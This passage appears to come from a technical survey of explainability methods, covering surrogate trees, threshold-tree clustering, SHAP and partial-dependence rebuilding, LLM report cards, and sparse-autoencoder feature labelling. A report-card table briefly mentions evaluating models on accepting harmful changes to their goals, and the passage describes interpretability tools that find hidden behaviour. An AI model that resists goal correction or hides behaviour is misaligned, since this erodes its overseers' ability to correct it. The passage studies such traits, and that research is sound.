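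Bastani and colleagues' trees matched the original model better than trees from CART, another standard program, in all 12 of their additional comparisons. The gain ranged from negligible to substantial. On an agreement score with a maximum of 1, their trees scored 0.970 against CART's 0.967 for a model of skin diseases, and 0.900 against 0.818 for a model of prostate cancer.

They also repeatedly extracted trees from a diabetes model to see whether the questions stayed the same. With 20,000 samples per question, two of their trees had the same feature and threshold at 67% of corresponding positions, compared with 25% for the older method. Because a third of the questions still changed between runs, an expert shouldn't assume that a threshold in the tree has any special importance in the model.

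Querying a model on generated inputs can also be expensive when a company charges for each use. By default, LIME makes 5,000 additional calls to explain one prediction. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these calls by fitting a curve for each feature to the model's existing answers on real inputs. The method repeatedly hides random features during fitting so that the curves for the remaining features still give a reasonable estimate. Because it uses only existing answers, the curves are not based on any evidence about kinds of input missing from the collection.

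Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) notes that these can come from a different distribution than the one used for fitting. Using California house prices, *Faithful to What?* (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network trained on the middle 80% of incomes. On the 10% of homes with the lowest incomes, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.289, where 1 is perfect. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends marking the regions where a surrogate is unreliable, because a single average can hide them.

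An expert looking for a network's mistakes also needs to know the tree's fidelity on the cases that the network gets wrong, which *NN2Rules* (2022) measures separately. The tree in the earlier loan example has 95% fidelity, but if all 50 of its disagreements with the network fell among the network's 100 errors, it would reproduce only half of those errors.

### Threshold trees for clusterings

A surrogate for a clustering can have almost perfect fidelity and still be a very poor clustering. The *k-means* method divides items into *k* clusters to minimize the sum of squared distances between items and the centre of their cluster. *k-medians* instead minimizes the sum of the absolute differences on each feature. Both can use every feature at once, so there may be no short explanation of why a supermarket customer is in one cluster rather than another.

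*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (Dasgupta, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2020) replaces the clustering with a *threshold tree*, in which each question compares one feature with a fixed value and each of the *k* leaves is a cluster. A tree for ten clusters has nine questions, so it uses at most nine features, even if the data have hundreds.

Running k-means and then training an ordinary decision tree on the resulting labels can fail to produce good clusters. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with 500 points very close to (−2, 0), another 500 very close to (2, 0), and two outliers at (−2, 100) and (2, 100). The best three clusters are the two large groups and the pair of outliers. An ordinary tree first separates left from right because this sorts nearly all the labels correctly, but this split also separates the two outliers. The tree has only one split left, which can isolate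 one outlier but leaves the other in a large group.

That tree puts 1,001 of the 1,002 points in the right cluster, a fidelity of 99.9%. But if the spread within the large groups is small enough to ignore, its k-means cost is about 9,980, compared with 8 for the best clustering. The right tree also has two questions, but its first is about height.

Dasgupta and colleagues' algorithm, *iterative mistake minimization*, finds this tree:

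1. It runs a standard clustering algorithm and assigns each point to the nearest of the *k* centres.
2. It considers every threshold on every feature that leaves at least one centre on each side.
3. It picks the threshold that separates the fewest points from their own centres. Each separated point is a mistake.
4. It ignores those points from then on and repeats steps 2 and 3 on each side, until every leaf contains one centre.

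In the example, every left-right threshold makes a mistake because it separates at least one outlier from the centre midway between the outliers. A height threshold makes no mistakes, so the algorithm chooses it first.

Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a tree of depth *h* with *k* clusters has a k-medians objective at most 2*h* + 1 times that of the original clustering, and a k-means objective at most 8*hk* + 2 times the original. A tree for ten clusters has a depth of four to nine, so the bound is a factor of 9 to 19 for k-medians and 322 to 722 for k-means.

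### The price of explainability

Some loss is unavoidable on certain data, whatever the algorithm. The *price of explainability* is the worst-case ratio between the cost of the best threshold tree and the cost of the best unrestricted clustering:

$$\text{price}(k)=\sup_{\text{data sets}}\ \frac{\text{lowest cost of a threshold tree with } k \text{ leaves}}{\text{lowest cost of any clustering with } k \text{ clusters}}.$$

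Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, nearly settle this price for k-medians and narrow the range for k-means.

| Objective | Upper bound from 2020 | Best upper bound | Best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-medians | Order *k* | $1+H_{k-1}$ | $(1-o(1))\ln k$ |
| k-means | Order $k^2$ | Order $k\ln\ln k$ | Order *k* |

$H_{k-1}$ is the sum $1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{k-1}$, and $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as *k* grows. For k-medians, the best tree's objective value is therefore at most 3.83 times that of the best clustering when there are 10 clusters, and at most 6.18 times when there are 100.

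A simple algorithm achieves the k-medians bound by repeatedly picking a random threshold from those that separate at least two of the remaining centres. The bound comes from the case where a point is at distance *d* from its own centre and at a much larger distance *D* from each of the other *k* − 1, with every centre in the direction of a different feature. While *j* distant centres remain, a random threshold separates the point from its own centre with probability about *d*/(*jD*). Separation raises the point's distance to about *D*, so the expected increase is about *d*/*j*. Summing these increases from *j* = *k* − 1 down to 1 and adding the original distance gives $d(1+H_{k-1})$. The hard part of Gupta and colleagues' proof is showing that no other arrangement is worse.

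For k-means, the two bounds differ by a factor of order ln ln *k*, and ln ln *k* is below 2 for up to 1,600 clusters. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026) still listed these bounds in March 2026. A more flexible kind of tree can reproduce any k-means clustering exactly, but *SpEx* (2025) notes that such trees are arguably harder to explain.

All these bounds describe the worst case, and Gupta and colleagues note that practical data often have good threshold trees. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding a tree whose cost is within a factor much smaller than ½ ln *k* of the best tree's. But anyone with a particular tree can compute its cost and compare it with the original clustering's, which is more informative about their data than the worst-case bounds are.

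### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

Some summaries describe each feature's effect with a curve instead of giving rules. To draw a *partial dependence* curve for income, a program sets every applicant's income to $20,000, averages the network's outputs, and repeats this for other incomes. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, test such explanations by using them to rebuild the model's predictions:

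$$g(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Here $c_j(x_j)$ is the height of feature *j*'s curve at the applicant's value, centred to average zero, and $\alpha_0$ sets the overall level. Nothing else can be adjusted, so a good score must come from the explanation.

Selbæk and Hammer also built curves from LIME and from SHAP, which divides each prediction into contributions from individual features. They used 13 real data sets and four kinds of *black box* (a model whose workings people cannot read). The table gives the share of variation in the black box's outputs that each rebuilt predictor reproduced. For the eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, it also gives the AUC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

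| Predictor | Variation in the black box's outputs reproduced | AUC on the true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | – | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 80% | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 70% | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 54% | 0.845 |

An *additive model* also gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results, but it learns the curves directly from the true outcomes.

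To check that the score depends on the explanation's content, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each curve. Predictors rebuilt from shuffled partial dependence curves always did worse than predicting the black box's average output. The same kind of test exposed problems with some established measures of explanation quality. Two of them, complexity and sparseness, gave the damaged explanation a better score about two-thirds of the time, because they favor explanations that concentrate on a few features, even if those features are the wrong ones.

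A sum of separate curves, one per feature, cannot represent an interaction between features. Suppose half the applicants are salaried and half are self-employed, and half of each group wants a large loan. The network approves large loans only for salaried applicants and small loans only for the self-employed. The approval rate is 50% for each type of job and each loan size, so both curves are flat and the rebuilt predictor gives every applicant a 50% chance of approval. A tree that splits on both features reproduces the network exactly.

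Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, adding up partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on artificial data with independent features, and did better only on real data, where features are related.

### Small sets of features

An expert may first want to know which features matter at all. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, look for a small set of features *K* that largely determines the model's decision. They define its *relevance* as

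$$\text{rel}(K)=\Pr_{x\sim D,\ z\sim D(\cdot\mid z_K=x_K)}[\,f(x)=f(z)\,].$$

This is the probability that the model makes the same decision about two random applicants who match on every feature in *K*. If the bank's network approves 90% of people with a certain income, two random people from that group get the same decision with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. A surrogate that approved everyone in the group would have a fidelity of 90% there.

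A greedy search adds whichever feature raises relevance most, and it can miss interactions. In the example with job type and loan size, each feature alone has a relevance of 50%, no better than knowing nothing, but the pair has a relevance of 100%. Koriche and Bounia's algorithm avoids this problem by writing the model as a weighted sum of basic patterns, each involving a particular group of features. The squared weights add up to 1, and

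$$\text{rel}(K)=\tfrac12\,(1+W_K),$$

where $W_K$ is the total squared weight of the patterns that use only features in *K*. The algorithm queries the model to find the patterns with large weights, drops features that contribute little, and tries every allowed combination of the rest. With probability at least 1 − δ, the relevance of the set it returns is within ε of the best possible for sets of up to *k* features.

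Koriche and Bounia tested the algorithm on small neural networks trained on nine real data sets. On the five they report in detail, it found the best set in 138 of 150 runs, compared with 110 for the greedy search. The practical difference was small, because the greedy search was never more than 0.018 below the best relevance. The greedy search also took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes to choose five features. The guarantee was weak in these tests, because ε was 0.35 and relevance ranges only from 0.5 to 1.

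The guarantee also assumes that features are independent. In a data set of criminal defendants, the best set of three features was whether a person was over 31, whether they were under 25, and whether they had more than two prior offences. Treating these features as independent makes the relevance calculation include people who are both over 31 and under 25.

### Explaining a complex model or training a readable one

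Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models people can read, rather than explanations of models they can't. An expert's objection to a rule in a readable model applies to the model itself, but an objection to a rule in a surrogate, which only imitates the original model, may not apply to the original. Rawal and colleagues show that when auditors explain a restricted model with a surrogate, others can contest the explanation by choosing a different surrogate.

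The loss of accuracy can be small for tabular data. In Selbæk and Hammer's comparison, the black box ranked 917 of every 1,000 pairs correctly and the additive model ranked 900 correctly. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be interpretable. The network matched XGBoost, a leading method that combines many trees, on two data sets and did slightly worse on another.

Selbæk and Hammer nevertheless think their results favor keeping the black box, though they don't claim to settle the dispute. The bank would get the higher accuracy, and the predictor rebuilt from SHAP did almost as well as the additive model, so the explanation would convey nearly as much about the task. A readable model can also lose more accuracy on other tasks. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions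 among many features. The TREPAN results are another reason to train a complex model first, because trees extracted from networks were more accurate than trees learned directly from the data. A bank could then deploy the extracted tree instead of the network.

Models that researchers call readable can also be hard to read. Some additive models include a contour map for each important pair of features, and *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that common training methods make these maps too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Restricting each map to a simple bell-shaped hill gave about the same accuracy as standard additive models on six data sets. Across 216 data sets, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) found that methods designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

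Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black-box network's lead over the additive model to interactions, which the curves cannot show. This weakens the case for keeping the network, because a bank that kept it for those 17 extra pairs per 1,000 would be relying on behaviour that its experts cannot inspect with this kind of explanation. For tabular data with a gap this small, the readable additive model seems the better choice when experts have to answer for individual decisions. If the gap is large, the bank has a reason to keep the network, but it needs a surrogate that can represent interactions, such as a tree.

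Rules and small trees help only if their features mean something to the expert, as income and debt do. A radiologist would learn nothing from a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,012, even if it described the network faithfully.

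## Describing a neural network in words

Researchers increasingly use short descriptions in ordinary language for models that process images or text, because rules about individual pixels or words can fail. Unlike a column in a table, a pixel has no fixed meaning. If the camera moves slightly, a wolf lands on different pixels, and a rule about the original pixels stops working. Similarly, a rule can test whether a complaint contains the word "great", but the word alone doesn't show whether the writer is being sarcastic. A language model usually writes the descriptions, using either a collection of the described model's outputs or the numbers inside its network.

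### Report cards for language models

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Report Cards*, had one language model summarize another's strengths and weaknesses on a topic such as high-school physics. Their procedure builds the card in rounds:

1. A program samples a few test questions, together with the answers that the model under study gave.
2. A second language model, the evaluator, writes a short assessment of those answers.
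3. The program adds the assessment to the card. If the card would become too long, the evaluator merges the old and new text.
4. The program repeats this with other questions.

According to one card, Llama 3 70B applied the equations of motion correctly but made errors in identifying action-reaction pairs. Cards tended to be too general when the evaluator wrote them in one pass. Admoni and colleagues had the same problem with written summaries of agents. They generated ten summaries of each agent, ranked them by how close each was in meaning to the average of all ten, and used the fifth closest because the closest ones tended to contain only general statements.

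To test the cards, Yang and colleagues gave a third language model the cards of two models and both models' answers to three new questions, then asked it to match the answers to the cards. They compared this with two baselines. The first replaced each card with four sample answers from the model. The second used no descriptions, only a fixed rule that assigned the better set of answers to the model with the higher overall score.

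| Topic | Report cards | Sample answers | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 75% | 71% | 72% |
| High-school physics | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| High-school biology | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Accepting harmful changes to its goals | 74% | 90% | 56% |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 80% | 95% | 60% |

Matching with the cards was 73% accurate in physics, compared with 50% for random matching and 70% for the fixed rule. Most of the physics cards' usefulness for matching could therefore have come from showing which of the two models was better. On the last two topics, the cards beat the rule by about 20 points, so they conveyed something more specific. Sample answers did better still, partly because models have recognizable turns of phrase. When Yang and colleagues removed these stylistic clues, the cards did better than the sample answers.

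An expert who wants to correct a model mainly needs to know its weaknesses. *TIDE* (2026) includes a prompt for describing only these. It gives a language model tasks that the inspected model failed and tasks that it passed, and asks for the broad abilities behind the failures. Without the passed tasks, the language model might attribute the failures to something that both groups share, such as long instructions.

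Asking a model to describe itself is easier but much less reliable. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares ways of predicting how language models behave on tests of traits such as sycophancy. The models' answers to abstract questions about themselves were close to useless, with an average predictive score of 0.04. An outside analyst who saw a model's past results scored 0.28. The average behaviour of other models scored 0.53, so a description has to be quite specific to add anything to what is true of language models in general.

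### Describing an image model from its probabilities

Report cards need a stock of test questions. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe image classifiers without any test images, training data or access to the network's internals. Their program only needs the probability that the classifier assigns to each class. To describe one class, it works as follows:

1. It starts with the prompt "a picture of a random object", and an image generator draws the picture.
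2. The classifier returns the probability that the picture belongs to the class.
3. The program compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones, and turns the result into a written instruction. If the probability has risen but is still tiny, for example, the instruction is to try strong variations in subject and setting.
4. One language model suggests edits to the prompt, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.
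5. When a prompt reaches a probability of 1%, the program has the generator draw each of its meaningful words separately. It keeps the five words whose pictures score highest.

The search ends when the classifier recognizes the class in ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. The 1% threshold is stricter than it seems, because an even split over the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, would give each class 0.1%.

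Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on 30 ImageNet classes and two kinds of classifier, ResNet-50 and the newer vision transformer (ViT). They compared UNBOX with CLIPDissect, WWW and DEXTER, which all need more access. The first pair of scores measures how well the five words match the class name, and the second measures how well they match real photographs of the class.

| Method | Access needed | Name, ResNet-50 | Name, ViT | Photos, ResNet-50 | Photos, ViT |
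|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Probabilities | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX is competitive given how little access it has, but these scores are an unreliable measure of how good a description is. The vision transformer recognized a "space bar" in almost any scene of someone typing, whether or not the key was visible. An accurate description of this behavior would match the class name poorly and so score low. A low score can therefore mean either that the description is wrong or that it accurately describes a flawed classifier.

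Testing a classifier with a known flaw avoids this ambiguity. In the Waterbirds data set, most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land, so classifiers learn to rely on the background. Starting from "a picture of a bird", UNBOX found "water" for one class and "branch" for the other. Carnemolla and colleagues used such words to find training images that went against the pattern, then retrained the classifier to do well on them. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 62.6% to 88.6%, close to the 89.9% that the same kind of retraining achieves with true group labels. Unlike the search, this repair requires the training images, which an outside auditor usually doesn't have.

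The method works poorly on anything that is hard to name. It failed on howler monkeys, whose photographs mostly contain dense foliage with subtle textures. It is also slow. Each round takes 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so the full 1,000 rounds take more than four hours for one class. Carnemolla and colleagues list human validation among their contributions but report no results from it, so it is unclear how well people can use the descriptions.

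### Asking questions instead of reading a summary

A description of five words per class will leave most of an expert's questions unanswered, but a complete description of an image model may contain thousands of rules. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) keeps the complete description in a database that users can query.

One database describes a classifier that recognizes types of scene. For each image, it stores small sets of objects that were enough for the classifier's decision, such as a bed and a wall for "bedroom". A user might ask what percentage of bedroom images involve both a bed and a wall. A language model translates the question into SQL, a database query language, and a program checks and runs the query. A second language model then puts the result into words, with example images in which the relevant objects are highlighted. The figures come from the database rather than being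 generated by a language model.

Vasu and Mangannavar trained the translator on 50,000 artificial questions built from 24 templates. Their main version, based on the language model Gemma 2 9B, gave these results:

| Test questions | Correct results |
|---|---|
| New questions of the 24 trained types | 95.2% |
| The same types, for a data set with other objects | 89.6% |
| Trained types with spelling mistakes | 79.6% |
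| Trained types in unfamiliar wording | 45.1% |
| Questions that need a new kind of query | 19.5% |

Hand-written matching rules scored 74.4% on the first test and 48.7% on misspelled questions. The last two rows combine to 35%, and they matter most for an expert exploring a model, whose questions won't follow a template. The translator got every question with a double negation wrong.

These errors are also hard to notice. Even on the last two sets of questions, 99.3% of the queries ran without an error message, because the translator fell back on the closest available template. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but it could mislead an auditor, since the reply may be a fluent and accurate answer to a different question. An interface could reduce this risk by stating in plain words which question it answered.

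Fluent answers can also hide how little data they are based on. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, GLARE answered that walls do 80% of the time and sofas 60%, but these figures come from only 15 images. The tests all measured whether GLARE retrieved the right data, not whether people understood the classifier better after using it.

### Labelling the features inside a network

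A network's outputs may not reveal why it produced them. Researchers can instead look at its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few *features* drawn from a large learned set. This training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so the features come without names and someone has to work out what each one responds to (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*).

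There are too many for people to do this by hand. The sparse autoencoders that Karne (2026) examines in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* have 16,384 features for each of the 62 layers of the language model Gemma 3 27B, about a million in all. At a minute per feature, labelling them would take some 17,000 hours. Language models therefore write the labels. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

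1. Find up to five inputs that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Have a language model describe in one sentence what they share.
3. Collect other inputs that activate the feature, and mix them with random inputs.
4. Give the description to a language model, have it mark which of these inputs match, and score its answers.

The standard test of a description is to have a reader who knows only the description predict the feature's activation or, for a summary of behaviour, the model's output.

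### How a vague label earns a high score

Suppose a feature responds to refusals of loan applications. One candidate label is "refusals of loans" and another is "text about money". The test set contains ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't. A common score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where *TP* is the number of activating passages that the reader marks correctly, *FP* the number of other passages marked by mistake, and *FN* the number of activating passages missed. A reader who simply marks everything gets 20/30, or 0.67, which is the baseline.

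In the easy version of the test, the other ten passages are random, and only one mentions money. In the hard version, all ten are about money but not about refused loans. In this hypothetical example, the precise label makes the reader miss one activating passage in both versions. In the hard version, the reader also wrongly marks one approved loan.

| What the reader knows | $F_1$, random passages | $F_1$, passages about money |
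|---|---|---|
| "Refusals of loans" | 0.947 | 0.900 |
| "Text about money" | 0.952 | 0.667 |
| Nothing, marks everything | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The vague label scores highest on random passages, by a narrow margin, but on hard passages it is no more useful than having no label. The score on random passages also doesn't show how often the vague label would mislead someone in practice. If one passage in ten mentions money and one in a thousand activates the feature, 99% of the passages that fit the label would not activate the feature.

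Another useful baseline is to give the reader the description of a different feature. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) does this for models that control robots. Over 12 tests, the reader's average AUC was 0.76 with the right description, 0.17 higher than with a swapped one. In one test the right description scored 0.97, but swapped descriptions scored 0.92 because several features responded to a robot carrying something. Another description scored 0.42, worse than guessing. With about 24 video clips per test, each score could be off by roughly 0.2, so the paper treats single descriptions as hypotheses.

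### Patterns in the strongest activations

A description can also fail because of the examples it is based on. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. A description based only on these would miss that the same neuron responded most to dated historical events in sentences from Wikipedia, and to characters taking things out of a pocket or a bag in novels.

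Bolukbasi and colleagues then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set was chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a single neuron. They also found one in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, which is an arbitrary mixture of all the neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences is no evidence that the neuron has a meaning, since arbitrary mixtures produce patterns about as often.

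Part of the explanation is that BERT represents similar sentences by similar activations, so the few sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to resemble each other. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the activation space, which is why the pattern changes between collections. Ten of the 164,246 Quora questions are a tiny, extreme sample, so they reveal little about what moderate activation means. UNBOX has a related weakness, because the pictures that raise a class's probability most may differ from the photographs the classifier is usually given.

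People's confidence in the name they give a feature is a poor sign that the name is accurate. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), in which people named the features of image models, gives examples of features that people named confidently but inaccurately.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing every label on several data sets. Testing on inputs that the labeller hasn't seen, as in step 3 above, is now common, but it catches the error only if those inputs come from a new source. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommend random directions as one of the baselines for any such method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a score may depend only weakly on which directions the autoencoder has learned, so automatic scoring still needs this baseline.

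Karne's test shows that labels in current use still have the problem. Karne took 300 sentences and selected features that responded to both the English original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described a topic rather than a language. If such a label is right, the feature should also respond to the same sentence in Serbian. The features missed Serbian sentences up to four times as often as reworded English ones. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word, yet the features missed Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as Latin. Selecting features on English and Russian probably exaggerates the first gap, but it can't explain the second. A safety team that relied on a feature labelled "violent content" would have no warning from the label that the feature worked less well in Serbian.

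Other errors appear only when someone compares features. In *DECODE* (2026), an expert examined one feature that responded to words such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and another that responded only to "state". Each feature's label was accurate by itself, but comparing them showed that the first feature covered words beginning with "sta" except "state", which is hardly a coherent concept. The experts in this study made little use of the automatic scores.

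The most demanding check of a feature's label is to change the feature and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Šekrst and Geld describe a 2025 experiment in which a language model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong label would probably have failed this test. But such experiments take a lot of work for each prompt, so nobody can run them on a million features.

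### Training a second model to describe activations

A more recent approach, which needs no fixed list of features, is to train a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, such as what goal the other model is pursuing. In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model trained this way matched or outperformed the best existing methods on tests of finding hidden behaviour. However, the question itself can suggest a plausible answer, according to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026).

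Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, therefore use no questions. They train two language models together. The first receives a single activation *h*, a long list of numbers from one point in a text, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second sees only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the numbers. The score for the rebuilt version $\hat h$ is

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

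where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to the descriptions, the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker well before it replied. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

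Details in the descriptions are often false. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recur at several neighbouring points in the text are more reliable than isolated ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check by other means.

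Šekrst and Geld object to the score itself because rebuilding an activation requires only enough information to identify it, just as a number plate identifies a car without describing its engine. A description could score well by quoting the surrounding text and still be wrong about what the model is doing with that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not require a description to be true or even readable.

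In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested this with questions whose answers they knew. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small language model, for facts such as an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essay, so the descriptions reveal information that is in the activations but missing from the model's direct answers. However, some of the scores peaked early in training and then fell while reconstruction kept improving, as would be expected from Šekrst and Geld's argument. Rewarding true claims and penalizing false ones briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague, since a vague description is less likely to contain a false claim.

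In the hardest test, Qwen3-8B sometimes gave a wrong answer after a misleading hint, and the descriptions had to reveal whether the hint had caused the error. Neither longer training nor an improved design helped. Bazzani and Mossing cite a related comparison in which several activation-based methods, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues warn that a describing model may simply reconstruct the original text from the activation and guess from that text. An auditor should therefore compare any description with what a careful reader could infer from the transcript alone.

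## Turning an expert's corrections of a summary into changes in the model

An expert who corrects a snapshot is correcting the model's own output, so the learner can look for a hypothesis that agrees with the correction. A correction to a summary is harder to use. Suppose the bank's surrogate tree refuses every self-employed applicant, and a loan officer objects. The bank could delete that branch, but this would not change the network that decides on loans. The network may not even have the fault, since the tree only approximates the network's behavior.

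An expert who objects to something in the summary can correct the model in three main ways. They can supply a counterexample for the training data, such as a self-employed applicant who deserved a loan. They can name a feature that the model should or shouldn't use. If part of the model is readable, they can also edit that part directly.

### Adding counterexamples

Popordanoska and colleagues call their version of the counterexample approach *explanatory guided learning*. It runs in a loop:

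1. The learner fits a classifier to the labelled examples it has.
2. It fits a small decision tree to the classifier's predictions and turns the branches into rules, usually 5 to 30 of them.
3. It shows the expert each rule together with the cases the rule covers.
4. The expert looks for a wrong rule and supplies a case that contradicts it, with the right label.
5. The learner adds this case to its training data and returns to step 1.

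One rule predicts that hepatitis patients aged 39 to 48 will die if their alkaline phosphatase, a blood measurement, is above 73. A doctor can judge that rule without reading every patient's file. If the rule is wrong, the doctor can point to a patient who met its conditions and survived.

The expert objects to a rule, but the learner receives only one labelled case. If the classifier also gets this case wrong, refitting moves its predictions in the right direction, though perhaps not far enough to change them for similar patients. If only the rule gets it wrong, the classifier already predicts the expert's label, so the extra example changes little and the same bad rule may appear in the next summary.

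### What a correct summary can hide

Popordanoska and colleagues also derive how wrong a model can be when its summary looks right. Let *h* be the learner's model and *h*\* the ideal model, with summaries *g* and *g*\*. Let *L* be the share of cases on which two models disagree, and let ρ be the largest disagreement between any model the learner could choose and its own summary. Then

$$L(h,h^*)\;\le\;L(h,g)+L(g,g^*)+L(g^*,h^*)\;\le\;L(g,g^*)+2\rho.$$

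If the expert corrects the summary until it matches the ideal model's summary, the middle term is zero, but an error of up to 2ρ remains. With ρ = 0.1, the model can still be wrong in up to 20% of cases.

For example, suppose both summaries consist of the rule "approve anyone who earns over $30,000". Among 1,000 applicants, the ideal model departs from this rule for 100 people with unusual circumstances, and the bank's network departs from it for a different 100. The summaries are identical, but the two models disagree about 200 applicants.

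Half of that error arises because the ideal model doesn't fit into one rule either. An expert who accepts the rule as roughly right will miss this error, but one who keeps looking for exceptions can do better, because the network's error is at most ρ if the rules make no mistakes. Some exceptions will always remain, though, when the truth is too complicated for a short list of rules.

The same analysis bounds the number of rounds. Suppose there are a million possible cases and a million possible summaries, and ten well-chosen examples are enough to identify the right summary. With 95% probability, a teacher who can find every mistake in each summary then needs at most about 209 rounds, and supplies at most about 3,500 examples on average. The proof assumes that the learner can then find a model with the corrected summary. This is the hard part of the problem, and in practice the learner just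 refits, with no guarantee of finding such a model.

### Narrative bias

Explanatory guided learning leaves the choice of cases to the expert because a learner that chooses its own questions may hide its worst mistakes. Such a learner usually asks about cases it is unsure of. It therefore rarely asks about *unknown unknowns*, the regions where it is wrong but confident. The expert watches it answer and forms an opinion of the model from cases that leave those regions out. Popordanoska and colleagues call the resulting gap *narrative bias* and define it as

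$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t)-R_T,$$

where $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's loss on the case shown in round *t*, and $R_T$ is the final model's expected loss over all cases. If a model is wrong on 2% of the cases it shows and 10% of all cases, the bias is −0.08. Under this definition, a negative value means that the model looks better than it is.

A learner that requests labels only where its predictions are uncertain can miss its confident mistakes. In one example, 100 red points form 25 small clusters on a five-by-five grid, with about four points in each, and 941 blue points fill the space between. The learner starts with five labelled points and soon finds a few red clusters. It then keeps requesting labels near the edges of those clusters, where its predictions are uncertain, and confidently labels the rest of the grid blue. After 140 queries, it has still found only a few of the clusters.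 An expert who saw only its predictions for the queried points would think it was doing well. If the expert instead saw a rule that labels a whole area blue, they could point out the red points there.

The table gives the average F1 score over 100 rounds on this data set, along with the tabulated narrative bias.

| How the next case is chosen | Average F1 | Tabulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| Learner picks uncertain cases | 0.52 | 0.34 |
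| Learner picks uncertain but typical cases | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Expert picks from each class, without a summary | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Expert uses the rules | 0.70 | −0.69 |

The large lead, at least 0.15, came on a data set designed to make the competing methods fail. On 15 ordinary data sets, the rule-guided method was best or tied for best on eight and behind on seven. Popordanoska and colleagues then added unknown unknowns to all 15 by flipping the labels of some clusters. This should have favoured the rule-guided method, but it was best or tied for best on only seven and behind on eight. On one data set of banknotes it scored 0.77, while a learner that chose its own questions scored 0.85.

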